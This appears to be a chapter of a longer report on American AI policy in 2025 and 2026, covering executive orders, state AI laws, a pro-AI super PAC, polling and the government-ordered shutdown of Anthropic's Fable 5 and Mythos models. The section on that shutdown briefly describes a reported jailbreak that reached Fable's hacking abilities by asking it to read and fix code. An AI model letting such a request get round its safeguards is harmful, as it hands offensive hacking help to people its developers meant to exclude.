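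Accelerationists have good reasons to take the saying seriously. OpenAI lost weeks of training to accidents in 2026. Japan shut down all its reactors after one disaster, and an AI accident that killed thousands could likewise bring restrictions far harsher than a 90-day wait. But the saying applies only if slower work prevents accidents, and a laboratory gains nothing from avoiding them if a careless competitor overtakes it.

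The day after Amodei's essay, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and efforts to make the promises "more than just talk". In the same post he called for faster work on spreading AI's benefits across countries, communities and companies, and said a handful of organisations must not control AI. Microsoft sells AI services to businesses everywhere, so it also benefits from wide adoption.

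His two aims are more compatible than the usual argument between accelerationists and pause advocates suggests. Most companies and schools are still far from using existing models well, and they would keep those models if frontier development slowed. A slowdown could even help them, because chips that laboratories don't use for training can run models for customers. Mowshowitz expects that laboratories would sell more AI if they moved some staff from raw capabilities to safety. The aims conflict later, when revenue from wider use pays for the next, larger training run and somebody has to decide whether the auditors can stop it.

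## Accelerationist policy in the United States, 2025 to 2026

For most of 2025 the American government saw little reason to let auditors or officials stop a training run. Donald Trump had returned to office with the support of Andreessen, Elon Musk and other technology investors, and he began by cancelling Joe Biden's AI policy.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and share the results with the government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed another, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave officials 180 days to write a plan for keeping America's "global AI dominance", and told them to find and undo anything agencies had done under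 Biden's order that hindered that goal.

Revoking Biden's order removed less than accelerationists sometimes suggest. The order had required developers to report to the government, but they never needed its permission. The reporting duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and hardly any had reached that size by January 2025. Trump also asked for AI systems free from "ideological bias", a new demand on developers.

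In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suspected that companies asking for regulation wanted to crush future competitors, which is Andreessen's theory of bootleggers. The speech changed no law, but the United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

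The accelerationist position did much worse in Congress. House Republicans had added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Even Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it.

The AI Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the AI Race", followed on 23 July. The law firm Skadden (2025) summarises its main tools as deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls. On the same day Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI, and keep "biased" AI out of federal offices. The plan was not purely accelerationist, as it also recommended research into how models work and government testing of frontier models for national security risks, which became important a year later.

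### Pressure on the states

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued another executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to deny the states on the list some of their federal broadband money; other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their own grants. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety and on the states' own purchase and use of AI.

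A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has repeatedly said. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the attempts to override the states over the following year was a statute. Trump could still make it expensive for states to keep such laws.

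Colorado looks like his clearest success. Its 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent algorithms from discriminating. Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a law that mostly requires notifying the people affected, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026. Federal pressure may not have been decisive, because Colorado had already postponed the original law and its governor had doubted it from the start.

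In Utah, the White House opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent before the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter of 12 February. The bill then died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary in June by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the technology industry's request for a veto.

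The largest states kept their laws:

| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Large frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (employment law) | January 2026 | Employers tell workers when AI affects hiring or dismissal, and may not use AI that discriminates |

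The two frontier laws resemble the reporting duty Trump had revoked. Neither requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. They also resemble each other, since New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing her state's bill with California's wording, as Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported. So frontier developers were far from facing the "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that Trump complained of.

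The complaint is fairer for ordinary online businesses. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel that some laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his worry that small firms will pull out of states where compliance is too hard.

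### Leading the Future

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, Andreessen's firm and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It backs politicians of either party who support a single national approach to AI regulation. It has separate affiliates for Democrats and Republicans, and a non-profit arm that doesn't have to name its donors.

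The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that its main committee disclosed only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given $25 million in all.

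The organisers copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent nearly $200 million around the 2024 elections and helped to unseat a senator critical of the industry. They also copied its habit of advertising on other subjects. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that the advertisements would discuss subjects such as immigration and jobs, even if that meant not mentioning AI.

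The group's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had promoted the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It spent $8 million against him, out of $27.38 million on all primaries, and he lost in June. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* attributes these figures to TechCrunch. His loss doesn't prove that the money defeated him, but other legislators could see that sponsoring such a law might hurt them politically.

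After that the group became more cautious. It still had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But Brockman and his wife cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees who favour stricter rules criticised them. The group mostly supported candidates who faced little competition, and The Intercept found that the two largest AI networks together had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

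Most of the group's candidates in close races lost in November. One was Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whom two committees in the network backed with $4.8 million. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that dozens of the group's other candidates won. Those wins are weak evidence of influence because most of these candidates were expected to win anyway. Democrats took both houses of Congress, and many Republicans would have lost in an election that favorable to Democrats with or without AI money.

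Supporters of regulation spent heavily too. Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Several Republicans it helped also lost, though it did better with Democrats.

### What voters think about speed

In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between two AI policies in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The government could keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or it could develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup included a drawback for each option, which is better than asking whether people like safety, but it didn't specify how much slower development would be or mention China.

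In a May 2026 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, but the wording of its questions cannot fully explain majorities this large.

In an NBC exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The question didn't measure views on AI alone, because it also covered data centres, which many people dislike because of their electricity bills. In polls before the election, voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote, according to HR NEWS. Accelerationists can fairly say that nobody has shown they lost the election over the speed of AI, but they have less reason to think that the public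 is on their side.

### How Fable 5 went offline

The administration's own view had begun to change in the spring. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company offered it to only about 50 organisations. The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to extend access to 120. In May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine their models before release. The office responsible for these reviews had been called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

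Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May inviting developers to submit their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. That day Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, each phoned the president. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, writes that Sacks feared the scheme would work like a licence and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump called off the signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

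Trump signed a weaker version of the executive order privately on 2 June. It cut the review to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Tech Policy Press reports that it also rules out mandatory licensing. PBS reported that the White House announced it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

Ten days later, on 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence from the Commerce Department to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the version with added safeguards that it sold to the public. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at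 short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities underneath. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the report came from Amazon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Lutnick's letter gave no details that would let anyone check the government's account.

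The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no earlier case of the department treating an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Lutnick also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to change that. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

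On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again. The same week the White House asked OpenAI to initially offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government has asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Fable returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks offline. In exchange, Anthropic promised to give the government its frontier models for testing before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

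### A "decel president"

Accelerationists had expected none of this from Trump. Sacks warned that the country was abandoning its strategy for winning the race "at our peril". In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky complained that "the AI party now has a hall monitor", the kind of figure Beff Jezos had started e/acc to mock. The phrase "decel president" comes from the 404 Media headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. "Decel" is the movement's insult for people who want to slow technology down. The phrase fits other decisions besides the Fable case. In September 2025, for example, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled foreign workers, whom AI laboratories hire in large numbers.

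The label "decel" is misleading in one respect. Pause advocates mainly want to slow training, whereas Lutnick stopped people from using a finished model because foreign hackers might misuse it. Anthropic could still train the model's successor, although the ban on foreign employees would have slowed that work if it had lasted. Users lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks, and the main safety gain was the promise of earlier testing.

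Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration before joining OpenAI, could not tell whether the government was attacking Anthropic or taking national security to an extreme. There was evidence for both. The Pentagon had called the company a "supply chain risk" in March, after it refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Mythos, yet officials had not examined its release as closely. But the later request to OpenAI suggests that they were worried about more than one company. Ball also found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the British away from American models. (Kahn (2026) collected these reactions in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.)

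### From the accord to the FRONTIER Act

After the attack on Hugging Face and the September dispute over pacing, Trump again chose voluntary promises. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord would please Thierer, who wants the government to help the industry regulate itself, but it would worry anyone who thinks a company gains an advantage by breaking such a promise.

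Congress was meanwhile looking for a compromise on state AI laws. In June, a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have frozen some state laws for three years, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against it. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would create national rules and stop states from adding obligations on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, which make up most of what California and New York require.

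The midterms changed the negotiations. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the industry would then get a national minimum instead of the single rulebook it has campaigned for. The new version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help to build their successors. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Anthropic was also circulating a draft bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz judged it weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

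At the start of December, Congress had still not overridden any state's AI law. Fiefia said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and he plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

### What the government removed, and what followed

Trump removed Biden's reporting duty and made federal permits for data centres easier to get. The permit change matters more because builders were waiting for electricity, but local officials and utilities make many of the decisions, and a federal order can't hurry them. Trump's officials also helped to stop or weaken laws in at least two states.

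The administration also loosened export controls on chips, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but according to Lau and colleagues none of them had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China. Accelerationists who want to beat China may not consider these controls an obstacle worth removing.

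Gains from these policies are much harder to find. In the December order Trump credited his policies with "trillions of dollars of investments", without saying how he had separated their effect from everything else. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta increased their capital spending by roughly two thirds in 2025, but they had already increased it by roughly three fifths in 2024, while Biden's order was in force. The simplest explanation is that demand for AI drove both increases.

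The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. The group's own economist made the estimate, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that he expects if companies adopt AI faster. California offers a small test of whether such laws hold companies back. Its frontier AI law has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic, both based there, released new frontier models throughout the year. The only forced withdrawal of a frontier model was imposed by the federal government. One year is too short to rule out slower effects, such as start-ups that never form.

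### Free markets and a friendly president

Accelerationists can defend their alliance with Trump on ordinary political grounds, because anyone who wants fewer rules has to persuade the people who make them. Free-market advocates have also long wanted a single national market, which fifty different sets of state rules could well damage.

But the alliance's reliance on Trump's personal decisions is hard to reconcile with premise 2. Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that a free economy needs a government bound by rules it has announced in advance, so that people can predict how officials will use their power and plan around it. In May 2026 the owners of two AI companies helped stop a testing scheme by telephoning the president, although two of their competitors supported it. In June Lutnick sent a letter that cut off users' access to a product. In November Trump pressed Nvidia's board to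 reinstate its chief executive. Some accelerationists may have welcomed the first and third interventions, but all three depended on officials' discretion.

Anthropic made much the same point about Fable, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Several of the investors Axios interviewed also wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. One of them, Mark Pincus, who had welcomed Trump's election in the name of effective accelerationism, said, "It's hard to build when there's a moving target."

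A new president can also cancel executive orders quickly, as Trump did with Biden's AI policy on his first day. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so its investors need to know what the rules will be under the next president too. Only Congress can give them that assurance, by passing a law, and from January Democrats will chair the committees that would write it.
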